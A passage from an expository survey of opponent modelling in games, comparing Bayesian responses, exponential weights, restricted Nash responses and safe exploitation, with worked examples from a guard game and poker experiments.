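If the intruder is A or B and the agent starts with even odds, the whole-posterior response catches about 0.32 more intruders on average than posterior-mode play, and about 0.74 more than sampling. These are totals for the whole game, however long it lasts. Hedging helps much more if evidence arrives slowly, or if the game is short and a single mistake does a lot of harm.

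### Responding to the average strategy

Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, prove that the agent's expected payoff against a distribution of strategies equals its payoff against a single strategy, the posterior mean. The agent can therefore find a best response to the whole distribution by finding one to the mean. The proof swaps the order of two sums. The agent's payoff is a weighted sum over the opponent's possible actions, so averaging the payoffs gives the same result as averaging the weights first. In the middle-post example, the mean is an intruder who comes Left with probability 0.55, and the best response is to take the middle post.

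The agent has to average over the candidates' complete plans. Suppose one candidate bets in both rounds of a hand and another never bets, and the two are equally likely. The agent will see two bets with probability 0.5. If it averaged each round separately, it would predict a bet with probability 0.5 in each round, and would therefore give two bets a probability of only 0.25. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, corrects this by averaging the probabilities of whole sequences of the opponent's actions.

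With a finite list, the mean takes a few multiplications. It is much harder to compute if the prior covers every possible strategy and the agent doesn't see the opponent's cards. Ganzfried and Sun compute it exactly for a small poker game in which the agent always holds a queen, and the opponent holds a king or a jack and makes a big or a small bet. Their algorithm adds one term for each way of dividing the observed bets between kings and jacks. For 101 big bets and 100 small ones, that is 102 × 101 = 10,302 terms, and the calculation took 19 milliseconds. The number of terms grows exponentially with the number of possible hands and actions, and the program often failed numerically when there were several hundred bets.

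Ganzfried and Sun compared this exact response with methods that use a list of strategies drawn from the prior, which never contained the opponent's exact strategy. After 25 hands with 1,000 candidates, the exact response earned about 0 per hand, and responding to the whole posterior over the list earned −0.007. Responding to the most likely candidate earned −0.27, and responding to one sampled from the posterior earned −0.30. With only ten candidates and 100 hands, the whole-posterior response fell to −0.31, while the exact response still earned about 0.

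The small list probably did badly because its posterior concentrated on a wrong strategy. The agent in this game never sees the opponent's cards, so a candidate can match the overall frequency of big bets and still be wrong about which card the opponent bets big with. As the posterior concentrates, the average becomes a single candidate, so playing against it is no longer a hedge.

A slightly wrong model does little harm, however. Let M be the largest payoff in absolute value and N the number of actions. Ganzfried and Sun show that if every probability in the model is within ε/(MN) of the truth, the payoff of any response changes by less than ε. The best response to the model therefore loses less than 2ε compared with the best response to the true strategy.

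Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick (2022), in *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, use the same approach in three-player poker. Their agent plays an equilibrium strategy while it collects its first observations, then switches to the best response to its model of the two opponents. They considered starting with random play, which might reveal more, but judged that the early losses would cancel out the later gains.

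### Planning for what each action will reveal

In the bluffing example, the one-round version of the whole-posterior response folds, but full planning calls. Full planning averages over the posterior for the entire remaining game, so it accounts for what the agent might learn.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's method for combining beliefs about types with planning is called Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, or HBA. It takes its types from Harsanyi and its planning rule from Richard Bellman, who expressed the value of a decision as its immediate payoff plus the value of the best choices that can follow. Albrecht and colleagues define HBA by two equations that refer to each other. For a repeated game they reduce to

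E(a, h) = Σ P(c | h) Σ c(b | h) Q(a, b, h)

Q(a, b, h) = u(a, b) + γ max E(a′, h′)

Here h is a history, a is the agent's action and b is the opponent's. The first equation gives the expected value of an action, averaged over the candidates c by their posterior weights and over the actions each candidate might take. The second gives the value of one outcome, which is the immediate payoff u plus the discounted value of the best next action a′. The new history h′ is h with this round's actions added. The agent works through every history that might follow and plays the action with the highest E.

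HBA needs no separate rule for exploration because the agent updates P(c | h) along the imagined histories as well as the real one. Suppose a seller meets the same buyer on two days and can ask for 3 or 6 each day. The seller believes the buyer will never pay more than 3 with probability 0.6, and will pay 6 with probability 0.4. Asking for 6 today earns 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 on average, less than the certain 3, so a seller using the one-round response asks for 3. Both kinds of buyer accept 3, so the seller learns nothing, asks for 3 again and earns 6 over the two days.

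The recursive calculation also accounts for what the seller will know tomorrow. If the seller asks for 6 today and the buyer accepts, the seller can ask for 6 again and earn 12 in total. If the buyer refuses, the seller can ask for 3 tomorrow. Asking for 6 today therefore earns an average of 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 3 = 6.6, which is more than the 6 earned by asking for 3 on both days, so the seller should ask for 6. With T days left, asking for 6 first is worthwhile if the probability that the buyer will pay it is more than 1/(T + 1), which is 10% with nine days left.

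This depends on updating beliefs inside the plan. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy originally computed the posterior from the actual history only and kept it fixed along imagined histories. Under that definition, the seller would value asking for 6 at 2.4 + 3 = 5.4, and would ask for 3 on both days. The later definition corrects this. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats Harsanyi's types and planning over beliefs as the same device in general, and shows that exploration follows from the planning equation without an added bonus.

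The computation needed grows quickly as the agent plans further ahead. If each player has two actions, every round has four possible outcomes, so the agent must consider 4^10, or about a million, histories to plan ten rounds ahead. For 20 rounds there are about a trillion. The number grows even faster with more players, actions or states. Some games allow a shortcut. In the original guard game, the posterior depends only on the net number of Lefts, so 20 nights can produce at most 41 different posteriors. But this shortcut doesn't work for candidates that react to the whole history.

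In practice, programs stop the calculation at a fixed depth or sample only some of the possible futures. A seller that looks only one day ahead will never test the buyer, so Albrecht and colleagues suggest that a separate exploration rule may still help when the depth is limited. They also note that the built-in exploration relies on the true types being on the list. The agent can only plan to distinguish between candidates on its list, so it has no reason to gather evidence about any other strategy.

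### Finding the mode without a list

Ganzfried calls an opponent-modelling method consistent if, against a fixed opponent, its model always approaches the opponent's true strategy. Ganzfried shows with two examples from rock-paper-scissors that the posterior mean of a finite list of candidate strategies is not consistent.

In one case, the opponent plays rock 80% of the time, but none of the three candidates plays rock more than half the time. Neither does any average of them, so the model never gets close to the opponent's true strategy. In the other case, the opponent plays all three actions equally often, which is exactly the even average of the three candidates. The posterior still concentrates on the candidate that plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, because it fits slightly better than either of the others alone. If the actions occur at their expected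 frequencies, the second-best candidate's weight relative to the leader's falls by about 6% every three rounds, and is less than 0.2% after 300 rounds.

Neither failure lowers the agent's payoff here. In the first example, the posterior settles on a candidate that plays rock half the time, and paper is the best response to both that candidate and the true opponent. In the second, the opponent plays all three actions equally often, so every response earns zero on average. Consistency is a standard for predictions, and a bad prediction lowers the payoff only if it leads to the wrong response.

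Nguyen and colleagues deal with the second kind of failure by assuming that the opponent picks a candidate afresh in each play, with fixed probabilities that their method estimates from the data. The method can therefore represent the intruder who tosses a coin every night to decide between A and B. When some mixture of the candidates matched the opponent, the method's regret fell below 1% of that of an agent that assumed random play, but it did no better than that agent when no mixture matched.

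Ganzfried's own method abandons the list and searches the whole space of strategies for the posterior mode. It describes a strategy by a number y for each sequence r of the opponent's actions, equal to the product of the probabilities that the strategy gives to those actions. It then maximises

Σ (α_r − 1) ln y_r + Σ ln(Σ q_r y_r)

The first sum comes from the prior, with α_r acting as a count of imaginary earlier observations. The second adds a term for each hand played. Its inner sum runs over the sequences the opponent might have followed given what the agent saw, and the weights q_r reflect the probabilities of the hidden cards. The logarithm is concave and the inner sum is linear, so the whole expression is concave if every α_r is at least 1. It then has no lower peaks where an algorithm could get stuck, and standard convex optimisation methods can find the maximum efficiently.

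The mode and the mean can still differ. If the agent in the guard game starts with α = 2 for each gate and sees seven Lefts in ten nights, the mode for the chance of a Left is 8/12, or 0.667, while the mean is 9/14, or 0.643. Ganzfried acknowledges that responding to the mode may not maximise expected payoff after a finite number of rounds, but the mode is much easier to compute.

The method is consistent under two conditions. First, the agent must have a set of strategies whose results, taken together, could come from only one opponent strategy. Second, it must keep playing each strategy in this set in a positive fraction of rounds. The true strategy's average log-likelihood then exceeds that of every other by a positive KL divergence, and the posterior concentrates on the truth. Playing the best response to the current model doesn't guarantee the second condition, so the agent still needs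 to explore. Meeting that condition can also make regret linear. If one of the required strategies isn't a best response to the opponent, the agent keeps earning less than it could in a fixed fraction of rounds, even though its model becomes correct.

Ganzfried tested the method in Kuhn poker, a three-card game, against 100 opponents drawn from the prior. The other methods each used a list of ten candidates. After 3,000 hands, the method earned 0.573 per hand on average, very close to the 0.576 earned by the best response to the true strategy. The whole-posterior response to the list earned 0.557, sampling 0.547 and posterior-mode play 0.537. The equilibrium strategy that did best against each opponent earned 0.173. Replacing the list improved the payoff by less than 0.04, while every list-based method beat equilibrium play by more than 0.36.

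Nguyen and colleagues relax the requirement to identify the opponent's exact strategy. If two strategies look the same to the agent whatever it does, they have the same best responses, so the agent needn't tell them apart. They also offer a faster way to find a mode. Their method models only the decisions that the opponent might have faced in the hands played so far and fills in the rest from the prior. In tests on a small poker game and a negotiation game, the method's regret was similar to that of Ganzfried's method. It fitted the model 269 times faster on average when the agent moved first and 32 times faster when the agent moved second.

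## The case for play that does not depend on the list

Every method described so far for exploiting an opponent relies on a model of that opponent. Some researchers object that an agent's payoff should not depend on that model being right. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) argue in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* that best responses are brittle, and that relying on them puts "an impossible burden" on choices the agent makes before play begins, such as which candidates to list.

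Ganzfried and Sun give several reasons why an agent's model of its opponent may be wrong. The opponent may be learning or adapting to the agent. The agent may have seen too few rounds to tell a habit from chance. Even an opponent with a fixed strategy may not fit the agent's prior. An opponent can also mislead the agent on purpose. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, discuss the "get-taught-and-exploited problem", in which the opponent plays one way until the agent adjusts, then exploits the adjustment.

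Johanson and colleagues measured this brittleness in two-player Texas hold'em. They computed approximate best responses to seven programs and played each response against all seven. The response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 millibets (thousandths of a small bet) a hand from it, nearly three times what a player who always folds would lose. The responses to the other six programs all lost to A60, by between 48 and 557 millibets a hand. Those six programs were poor models of A60, but winnings fall much less when the model is close to the true opponent. For example, two of the programs came from the same equilibrium computation, stopped at different points. The response to one won 75 millibets a hand from the other, compared with 106 for the correct response.

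### The equilibrium guarantee and its price

In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium play avoids this risk because its guaranteed payoff doesn't depend on any belief about the opponent. In Johanson and colleagues' tournament, an approximate equilibrium strategy did not lose to any of the seven programs.

However, the agent may gain little from a weak opponent. In the guard game, tossing a coin earns the same 0.5 a night against an intruder who always comes Left. In poker, equilibrium play wins something from weak opponents, because some mistakes lose money against any sound strategy, but it doesn't adapt to exploit them. Ganzfried and Sandholm give the example of an opponent who always folds. The agent should raise every hand, but an equilibrium strategy sometimes folds a bad one. Against A60, the approximate equilibrium strategy won 93 a hand, about 4% of what the best response won.

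The guarantee is also limited to two-player zero-sum games. Ganzfried and Sun point out that other games can have several equilibria. An agent that plays its part in one of them has no guarantee if the other players follow a different equilibrium or none at all.

### Exponential weights

An agent can also learn which actions pay well without modelling the opponent at all. In the exponential weights method, each action a starts with a weight of 1. After every round the agent updates all the weights:

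new weight of a = old weight of a × exp(η × u(a))

Here u(a) is what the agent would have earned from action a in that round, and the learning rate η controls how strongly the agent reacts. The agent then chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. The guard game suits this method because the agent learns each morning what it would have earned at each gate.

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, there are K actions and the game lasts T rounds, the agent's expected regret against the best fixed action is at most

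ln K / η + ηT / 8

The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at K. If the best fixed action earns G in total, its weight ends at exp(ηG), so the final total weight is at least exp(ηG). Each round multiplies the total by a factor equal to the average of exp(η × u(a)) under the agent's probabilities. By Hoeffding's lemma, this factor is at most exp(η × the agent's expected payoff + η²/8). If E is the agent's total expected payoff, then exp(ηG) ≤ K × exp(ηE + η²T/8). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the bound on G − E.

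A high learning rate makes the first term small and the second large. The bound is smallest at η = √(8 ln K / T), where it equals √(T ln K / 2). With two gates, that is 5.9 over 100 nights and 59 over 10,000, so the bound on regret per night falls from 0.059 to 0.0059. The bound holds however the opponent chooses its moves, even if it knows the agent's probabilities for tonight, as long as it can't see which gate the agent draws.

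### Bayes' rule as the same update

Bayes' rule is exponential weights applied to predictions. Suppose a candidate's loss each round is its log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the opponent's actual move. With a learning rate of 1, exponential weights multiplies the candidate's weight by exp(−loss), which equals that probability, and Bayes' rule multiplies by the same factor before normalizing.

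The guarantee on predictions is stronger than √T. The posterior-weighted average of the candidates gives the whole history a probability of Σ P(c)L(c), which is at least P(c)L(c) for any candidate c. The average's total log-loss therefore exceeds that of c by at most ln(1/P(c)). With even odds on A and B, the excess is at most ln 2, or about 0.69, however long the game lasts and whether or not the true strategy is on the list.

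But a low log-loss doesn't guarantee a good payoff. Suppose the alternating intruder starts at Left. After every second night, the average prediction has exactly the same total log-loss as A and as B, so its regret in log-loss is zero. But after each night at Left, an agent using posterior-mode play or the whole-posterior response guards Left again, and the intruder comes to Right. If the agent tosses a coin when the odds are even, it catches the intruder on a quarter of nights, while an agent that never changed gates would catch the intruder on half.

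| Method, over 100 nights | Average payoff a night | Regret against the best fixed gate |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior-mode play or whole-posterior response | 0.25 | 25 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.40 | 10 |
| Exponential weights, η = 0.24 | 0.47 | 2.9 |
| Equilibrium play | 0.50 | 0 |

In this game, Thompson sampling is a form of exponential weights over the two gates. Each Left multiplies the odds of guarding Left by 0.7/0.3, or exp(0.85), so the learning rate is 0.85. This rate depends on how much A and B disagree, not on the game's length. With a fixed rate, the ηT/8 term grows linearly, and so does the agent's actual regret, which reaches 100 after 1,000 nights. The agent could restore the √T guarantee here by raising each likelihood to a power below 1 before updating, about 0.28 for a game of 100 nights, but it would then learn more slowly when the list was right.

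### Regret when the opponent responds

The bound for exponential weights compares the agent with a fixed action played against the moves the opponent actually made. It does not account for how the opponent might have responded to that action.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, suppose a player who cooperates with a defector earns 0. Defecting then earns at least 1 more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does in that round. Each round of cooperation therefore adds at least 1 to the agent's regret, so an agent whose regret is of order √T can cooperate in only about √T rounds. Against tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, this agent earns about 1 a round when it could have earned 3 by cooperating. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) note in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that two tit-for-tat players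 have linear regret by the usual measure, although they always cooperate with each other. With these payoffs, each player's regret is 2 a round, because the measure assumes that the other player would have kept cooperating with a defector.

Policy regret instead compares the agent's payoff with what the best fixed policy would have earned, given how the opponent would have responded to that policy. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns 3 a round and always defecting earns about 1, so an agent that always defects has a policy regret of about 2 a round. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) calls ordinary regret inadequate against opponents that adapt.

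That paper assumes that the opponent's policy depends only on the agent's last m policies, so the opponent's response stops changing once the agent has repeated a policy m times. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) also uses policy regret, and lets the opponent respond to the agent's current and earlier policies.

If the opponent has a short memory, the agent can test policies. Against tit-for-tat, it could cooperate for 20 rounds and then defect for 20. Ignoring the first round of each block, it would see that cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1. Against an opponent that defects forever after one defection, the same test would permanently end cooperation. Liu and colleagues prove that regret can be linear in the worst case if the opponent has perfect memory. Limiting the opponent's memory to a fixed number of rounds isn't enough, because players can carry information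 forward through their own moves. For example, an opponent that defects whenever either player defected in the previous round remembers only one round, but after one defection it keeps defecting forever because each of its defections triggers the next.

Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of earlier rounds fades exponentially. Their benchmark is more demanding than a fixed policy because it can respond to the history and change slowly over time. If the opponent also changes slowly, one of their algorithms brings regret per round below ε after on the order of Δ/ε⁴ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, where Δ is the total change in the opponent's and the benchmark's strategies. For a given Δ, halving the regret per round takes 16 times as many rounds. These guarantees don't require a list, but they rely on assumptions about the opponent's memory, which can also be wrong.

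### Restricted Nash responses

A restricted Nash response uses a model of the opponent but limits the damage if the model is wrong. Johanson and colleagues suppose that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever is worst for the agent. The agent plays its equilibrium strategy for this modified game, which is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1.

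Suppose the agent plays rock-paper-scissors for stakes of 1, and its model is that the opponent always plays rock.

| p | Agent's strategy | Payoff if the model is right | Worst-case payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Each action with probability 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Paper with probability 2/3, rock with probability 1/3 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | −1 |

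In the middle row, the agent mostly plays paper to beat rock, but plays some rock in case the opponent switches to scissors. Mixing equilibrium play with the best response is less effective. To keep its worst-case loss to 0.33 with that mix, the agent could use the best response only a third of the time, and would earn 0.33 against rock instead of 0.67.

Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same worst-case payoff does better against the model. The restricted response maximises

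p × (payoff against the model) + (1 − p) × (worst-case payoff)

If another strategy had an equal worst case and did better against the model, its total would be higher, which is a contradiction.

In the poker tournament, Johanson and colleagues chose p so that each response could lose at most about 100 millibets a hand relative to equilibrium play. The restricted response to A60 won 582 millibets a hand from A60, about a quarter of what the best response won but six times what the equilibrium strategy won. Across all eight opponents, including the equilibrium program, it won 78 on average, while the equilibrium strategy won 56 and the best response lost 142. However, three of the seven restricted responses had lower averages than the equilibrium strategy.

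They also built players that chose among four prepared responses with an upper-confidence algorithm. Against two programs that none of the responses had been designed for, the player with restricted responses won more than the equilibrium strategy, while the player with best responses did poorly.

In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) adjust p during play. Their agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and models only the deviations that its data confirm. It computes a restricted response, calculates exactly how much that response could lose to a worst-case opponent, and plays it only if the loss is within a set limit. A wrong model can reduce the agent's gains but can't push its possible loss past the limit. Against one opponent in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, setting p to 0.5 kept 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exposure. Mixing equilibrium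 play with a best response to the same kind of model exceeded the limit by a factor of 13.6.

The budget applies to each hand, so at 0.15 chips a hand, the guarantee permits an expected loss of up to 120 chips over an 800-hand match. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies a similar limit to every strategy the agent plays, including those it uses only to gather information.

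### Safe exploitation

Safe exploitation is a stricter standard, under which the agent may depart from equilibrium play only if its total expected payoff does not fall below what equilibrium play guarantees. Ganzfried and Sandholm explain why risking only past winnings does not meet this standard. Suppose an agent has won $50 in the first 50 rounds of a game with value zero, and now risks losing $1 a round for the next 50. The agent may simply have been lucky against an opponent playing an equilibrium strategy. In that case, its expected payoff over all 100 rounds can be negative when averaged over all the ways the first 50 could have gone.

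According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023), Ganzfried and Sandholm disproved in 2015 their own 2011 conclusion that safe exploitation was impossible. They did so by counting gifts instead of winnings. An opponent gives a gift when its strategy is not a best response to one of the agent's equilibrium strategies, so that it gives up expected payoff regardless of how the cards fall.

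The original guard game has no gifts, because the coin earns 0.5 whichever gate the intruder chooses. Even an intruder who always chooses Left makes no mistake by this standard, so the agent can't safely exploit it. Suppose the intruder can also enter through a lit courtyard, where the agent catches it from either gate. Choosing the courtyard is a gift of 0.5, because the coin then earns 1 instead of 0.5.

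The agent keeps a budget k, which starts at zero. Each morning it adds to k the expected payoff of its own strategy against the route the intruder took, minus 0.5. It departs from the coin only if k would stay at or above zero in the worst case. After one visit to the courtyard, k is 0.5, so the agent can guard Left for a night. If the intruder comes Left, k rises to 1. If the intruder comes Right, k falls to zero and the agent goes back to the coin.

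If the intruder behaves like candidate A after its visit to the courtyard, the agent earns 0.7 a night for as long as the budget lasts, and there is a 57% chance that the budget never runs out. Whatever the intruder does, the agent's expected total payoff after T nights is 0.5T plus the expected value of k. Since k is never negative, the agent does at least as well on average as it would by tossing the coin every night.

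This accounting requires an exact equilibrium strategy, which is often unavailable in large games. Jeary and Turrini instead use the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting strategy as the baseline. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) makes a similar change. It calls the traditional standard "overly rigorous" because strategies for large games are usually exploitable already, and it requires only that adapting to an opponent not make them more exploitable.

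### The cost when the list is right

The main objection to all these methods is that they earn less when the agent's list is good. In the guard game, four net Lefts are enough to make a Bayesian agent 97% sure of A. Exponential weights tuned for 100 nights needs about 15 net Lefts before it guards Left 97% of the time. If the intruder is A, that takes about 38 nights on average, compared with ten for the Bayesian agent. With tuning for 10,000 nights, it takes about 360 nights. Ganzfried's Kuhn poker test also showed that a list can be useful without being perfect.

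Li, Handina and colleagues (2024) show in *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* that some of this loss is unavoidable. They analyse matching pennies, which is the guard game with different payoffs. Suppose the agent plays the best response to its beliefs with probability λ and otherwise tosses the coin. On the guard game's scale, it falls short of the best response to the opponent's actual strategy by at most (1 − λ)/2 a night if its beliefs are right, and by at most (1 + λ)/2 if they are wrong. With λ = 0.6, these figures are 0.2 and 0.8. Li and colleagues prove that no strategy can improve on one figure without worsening the other.

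Ganzfried and Sun also think it "excessively conservative" to prepare for an opponent that plays perfectly against the agent whenever the opponent departs from the model. If the agent is fairly confident in its model, they suggest preparing for strategies close to that model. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* similarly uses a set of possible strategies that contains the true one with high probability. The agent's expected payoff is then above the equilibrium guarantee with high probability, but if the opponent changes its strategy after the agent has collected its data, the new strategy may be outside the set.

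## What experiments show about the ways of responding

Southey and colleagues compared sampling, posterior-mode play and the whole-posterior response in matches between poker programs. The three did about equally well against most opponents. However, the agent's list of candidates almost certainly never contained the opponent's exact strategy, and later experiments show that the effect of a missing strategy depends heavily on the game and on where the candidates come from.

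### The likelihood of a poker hand

Southey and colleagues assume that the deck is fair and that the opponent plays the same strategy in every hand. To update its posterior, the agent then needs only the probability that each candidate gives to the hand just played. If nobody folds, the hand ends in a showdown and both players reveal their cards. The likelihood of the hand under candidate c is then proportional to

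L(c) = Π c(b_i | d, h_i)

where d is the opponent's private cards, b_i is its i-th action, and h_i is the betting and the shared cards up to that point. The full expression also includes the probabilities of the deal and of the agent's own actions, but these are the same for every candidate and cancel out.

If either player folds, the agent doesn't see d. It has to add up the same product over all the cards the opponent could have held:

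L(c) = Σ_d Π c(b_i | d, h_i)

Leduc hold'em, the smaller of the two games tested, has a deck of six cards, which we can treat as two kings, two queens and two jacks. Suppose the agent holds a queen, the opponent raises, and the agent folds. A cautious candidate raises with 90% of its kings, 50% of its queens and 10% of its jacks. A reckless candidate raises half the time with any card. Of the five cards the opponent could hold, two are kings, one is a queen and two are jacks, so the cautious candidate raises with probability (2 × 0.9 + 0.5 + 2 × 0.1)/5 = 0.5. The reckless candidate raises with the same probability, so the folded hand doesn't change the posterior. If the agent had called and the opponent had shown a jack, the likelihood would have been 0.1 for the cautious candidate and 0.5 for the reckless one, and the odds on the reckless candidate would have risen fivefold.

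### The design of the matches

In Leduc hold'em, each player receives one private card and bets, then a shared card appears and the players bet again. At the start of each match, Southey and colleagues drew 1,000 candidate strategies from a broad prior. The prior treats every decision separately and on average gives equal probability to folding, calling and raising.

This prior would not work in Texas hold'em, which has about 10^18 states. A player almost never meets the same situation twice, and under this prior it could not apply what it learned in one situation to another. Southey and colleagues therefore had an expert reduce a strategy to ten numbers, such as how often a player bluffs compared with the game-theoretic optimum. Five describe the opponent's play, and the other five describe how the opponent thinks the agent plays. Drawing these numbers at random produces whole strategies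 whose decisions are consistent with one another.

Each match lasted 200 hands. Southey and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 matches for each pairing in Leduc hold'em and 280 in Texas hold'em. The opponents were strategies drawn from the prior, an exact equilibrium player for Leduc hold'em, and a learning program called Frequentist, which estimates an opponent's habits from observed frequencies without using a prior.

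### Results against each opponent

Against opponents drawn from the prior in Leduc hold'em, the three responses won similar amounts. Posterior-mode play and sampling reached a steady winning rate within ten hands, while the whole-posterior response was more erratic and took longer. All three won more from these opponents than Frequentist did. Southey and colleagues caution against reading much into this, since a Bayesian player's best case is an opponent drawn from its own prior.

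Against the equilibrium player, which nobody can beat on average, the three responses were also alike because one candidate dominated the posterior within 20 hands. These matches therefore provide little evidence about which method is better.

Frequentist did slightly worse against the equilibrium player than the Bayesian programs. It could estimate that its opponent always had the winning hand, which no real strategy can achieve. It would then fold so often that it never saw the cards that could correct the estimate. The Bayesian programs couldn't arrive at this estimate, because every candidate on their lists was a strategy that could be played.

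The whole-posterior response did substantially worse than the other two against one learning opponent, Frequentist. Southey and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this result.

The Texas hold'em experiments tested only the sampling response. The whole-posterior response had not been implemented for that game, and posterior-mode play was expected to behave much like sampling. Over 200 hands against opponents drawn from the expert's prior, sampling won about as much as Frequentist, with a small advantage late in the match.

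### A missing strategy from the start

In the version of Leduc hold'em that Nguyen and colleagues used, each player may have to act in any of 468 distinguishable situations, and a strategy assigns probabilities to the actions in each one. When the prior is continuous, the chance of drawing any particular strategy exactly is zero, so the 1,000 candidates almost certainly didn't include the opponent's strategy, even when the opponent came from the same prior.

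Even near matches are rare. Suppose a strategy consisted of only ten independent probabilities, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A random candidate would have a 19% chance of coming within 0.1 of the opponent's value on a given one, but only about a 1 in 16 million chance of doing so on all ten. The chance that a list of 1,000 contained such a candidate would be about 1 in 16,000. Candidates can still be useful without being this close, because many situations seldom arise and many errors don't change the best response.

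The equilibrium player was probably even further from the strategies on the list. A sound player never folds the best possible hand, but a typical strategy drawn from this prior folds it about a third of the time when facing a bet with the option to fold, call or raise.

The posterior concentrated quickly because one candidate fitted the observed hands much better than the other 999, but that candidate may still have fitted them poorly. In the guard game, an intruder who comes Left with probability 0.6 is neither A nor B, yet after 20 nights the average log odds correspond to 97% confidence in A.

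Posteriors concentrate just as fast when the list of candidates includes the true strategy. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, tested the planning method HBA in 78 repeated games with two actions per player. They gave the agent ten candidate types, always including the true one. The agent often identified the true type in three to five rounds, and usually in fewer than 20. The agent therefore can't tell from the speed of concentration whether the most probable candidate is the true strategy.

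Albrecht and colleagues found that different priors often led to different payoffs, even long after the agent had identified the opponent's true type. The prior affected the agent's first few moves, and the other player's reactions to those moves changed the course of the game. Looking further ahead could reduce this effect, because the agent could notice that its opening had been poor and correct course. But if the agent still didn't look far enough ahead, the extra planning sometimes made the effect larger.

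### When more evidence lowers the payoff

Ganzfried and Sun compared the same three responses in their game with a king, a jack and two bet sizes, in which the agent never sees the opponent's card. The table shows the average payoff per hand when each list had ten candidates.

| Hands observed | Whole-posterior response | Posterior-mode play | Thompson sampling | Equilibrium play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
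| 0 | −0.066 | −0.170 | −0.212 | −0.375 |
| 10 | −0.090 | −0.206 | −0.225 | −0.375 |
| 25 | −0.163 | −0.266 | −0.284 | −0.375 |
| 100 | −0.313 | −0.308 | −0.373 | −0.375 |

All three list-based methods did worse as the number of observed hands grew. After 100 hands, sampling was hardly better than equilibrium play, and the whole-posterior response no longer did better than posterior-mode play.

The payoffs explain why responding to a wrong candidate loses so much here. After a big bet, calling wins 11 from a jack and loses 11 to a king, while folding loses 1. The agent should therefore fold if the chance of a king is above about 0.545. If a candidate bets big with half its jacks, the agent should fold to it when it also bets big with more than 60% of its kings. A random candidate can easily exceed that threshold, so the best response to it is often to fold. But the overall frequency of big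 bets doesn't show whether the real opponent favours kings or jacks. Averaged over the opponents the agent might face, the two cards are equally likely after a big bet, so calling earns zero on average and folding loses 1.

Increasing the number of candidates from ten to 1,000 helped only the whole-posterior response, which then earned close to zero after 25 hands. The other two methods did about as badly as before. They respond to one candidate at a time, so they still act on that candidate's accidental habits, however many others are on the list.

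### The most recent head-to-head test

Ganzfried's 2025 Kuhn poker experiment directly compared sampling with posterior-mode play. The ten candidates and the 100 opponents came from the same prior, so the list again lacked the exact opponent. To reduce the effect of luck, Ganzfried gave all three list-based methods the same candidates, cards and random numbers for choosing actions, and scored them by expected payoff.

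All three finished with payoffs within 0.04 a hand of what the best response to the true strategy would earn. Their payoffs had changed little since the first few hundred hands, which suggests the remaining loss came from the candidate list, not from too little evidence.

Sampling beat posterior-mode play by 0.01 a hand in Kuhn poker, but lost to it by 0.02 to 0.07 in Ganzfried and Sun's test with ten candidates. This fits the theory, because the agent's choices in Kuhn poker affect whether it sees the opponent's card, so it can learn by trying another response. In Ganzfried and Sun's game, the agent gets the same evidence whatever it does, so sampling only adds bad choices. The Kuhn poker gap is too small to be strong evidence, though, and Ganzfried describes the three methods as performing very similarly. None of these studies compares sampling with posterior-mode play in a game larger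 than Leduc hold'em.

Some losses in short matches are not caused by a missing strategy. Hoehn (2006) also studied Kuhn poker in *The Effectiveness of Opponent Modelling in a Small Imperfect Information Game*, but searched over all possible values of the opponent's probabilities instead of a list of strategies. One of these probabilities is η, the probability that the opponent calls a bet when it holds the queen. When the agent bets with a king, the opponent is equally likely to hold the jack, which it always folds, or the queen, which it folds with probability 1 − η. The agent doesn't see the folded card, so the likelihood of each fold is proportional to 1 + (1 − η), or 2 − η.

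If the agent has bet ten times with a king and seen three calls and seven folds, the likelihood is proportional to η³(2 − η)⁷, which is highest at η = 0.6. This estimate is twice the observed calling rate because the opponent probably held a jack in about half the hands.

Hoehn's methods did not always find the best response within 200 hands, even with a fixed opponent and no strategy ruled out in advance. In most cases they found a response that earned more than equilibrium play. Against two of the test opponents, the starting estimates already gave a good response, and the average payoff fell at first because unlucky early hands sometimes produced a bad model. Luck can therefore matter in a match of 200 hands, the length Southey and colleagues used, even in a three-card game.

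### Opponents outside a prepared library

Nguyen and colleagues separated three cases that earlier experiments had mixed together. The opponent was either a member of the agent's library, a mixture that drew a strategy from the library before each play, or a strategy that no mixture could reproduce. The library had 48 strategies for Leduc hold'em and 60 for each of two versions of a negotiation game. The study tested only one of the three ways of using a posterior over the library, the whole-posterior response. Two of the comparison methods need no library and play the best response to the most probable of all possible strategies.

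The score is the agent's regret divided by the regret of an agent that assumes the opponent plays at random. A score of 0 means a perfect response, and a score of 1 means the model was no better than assuming random play. All the methods first learned from the same recorded games.
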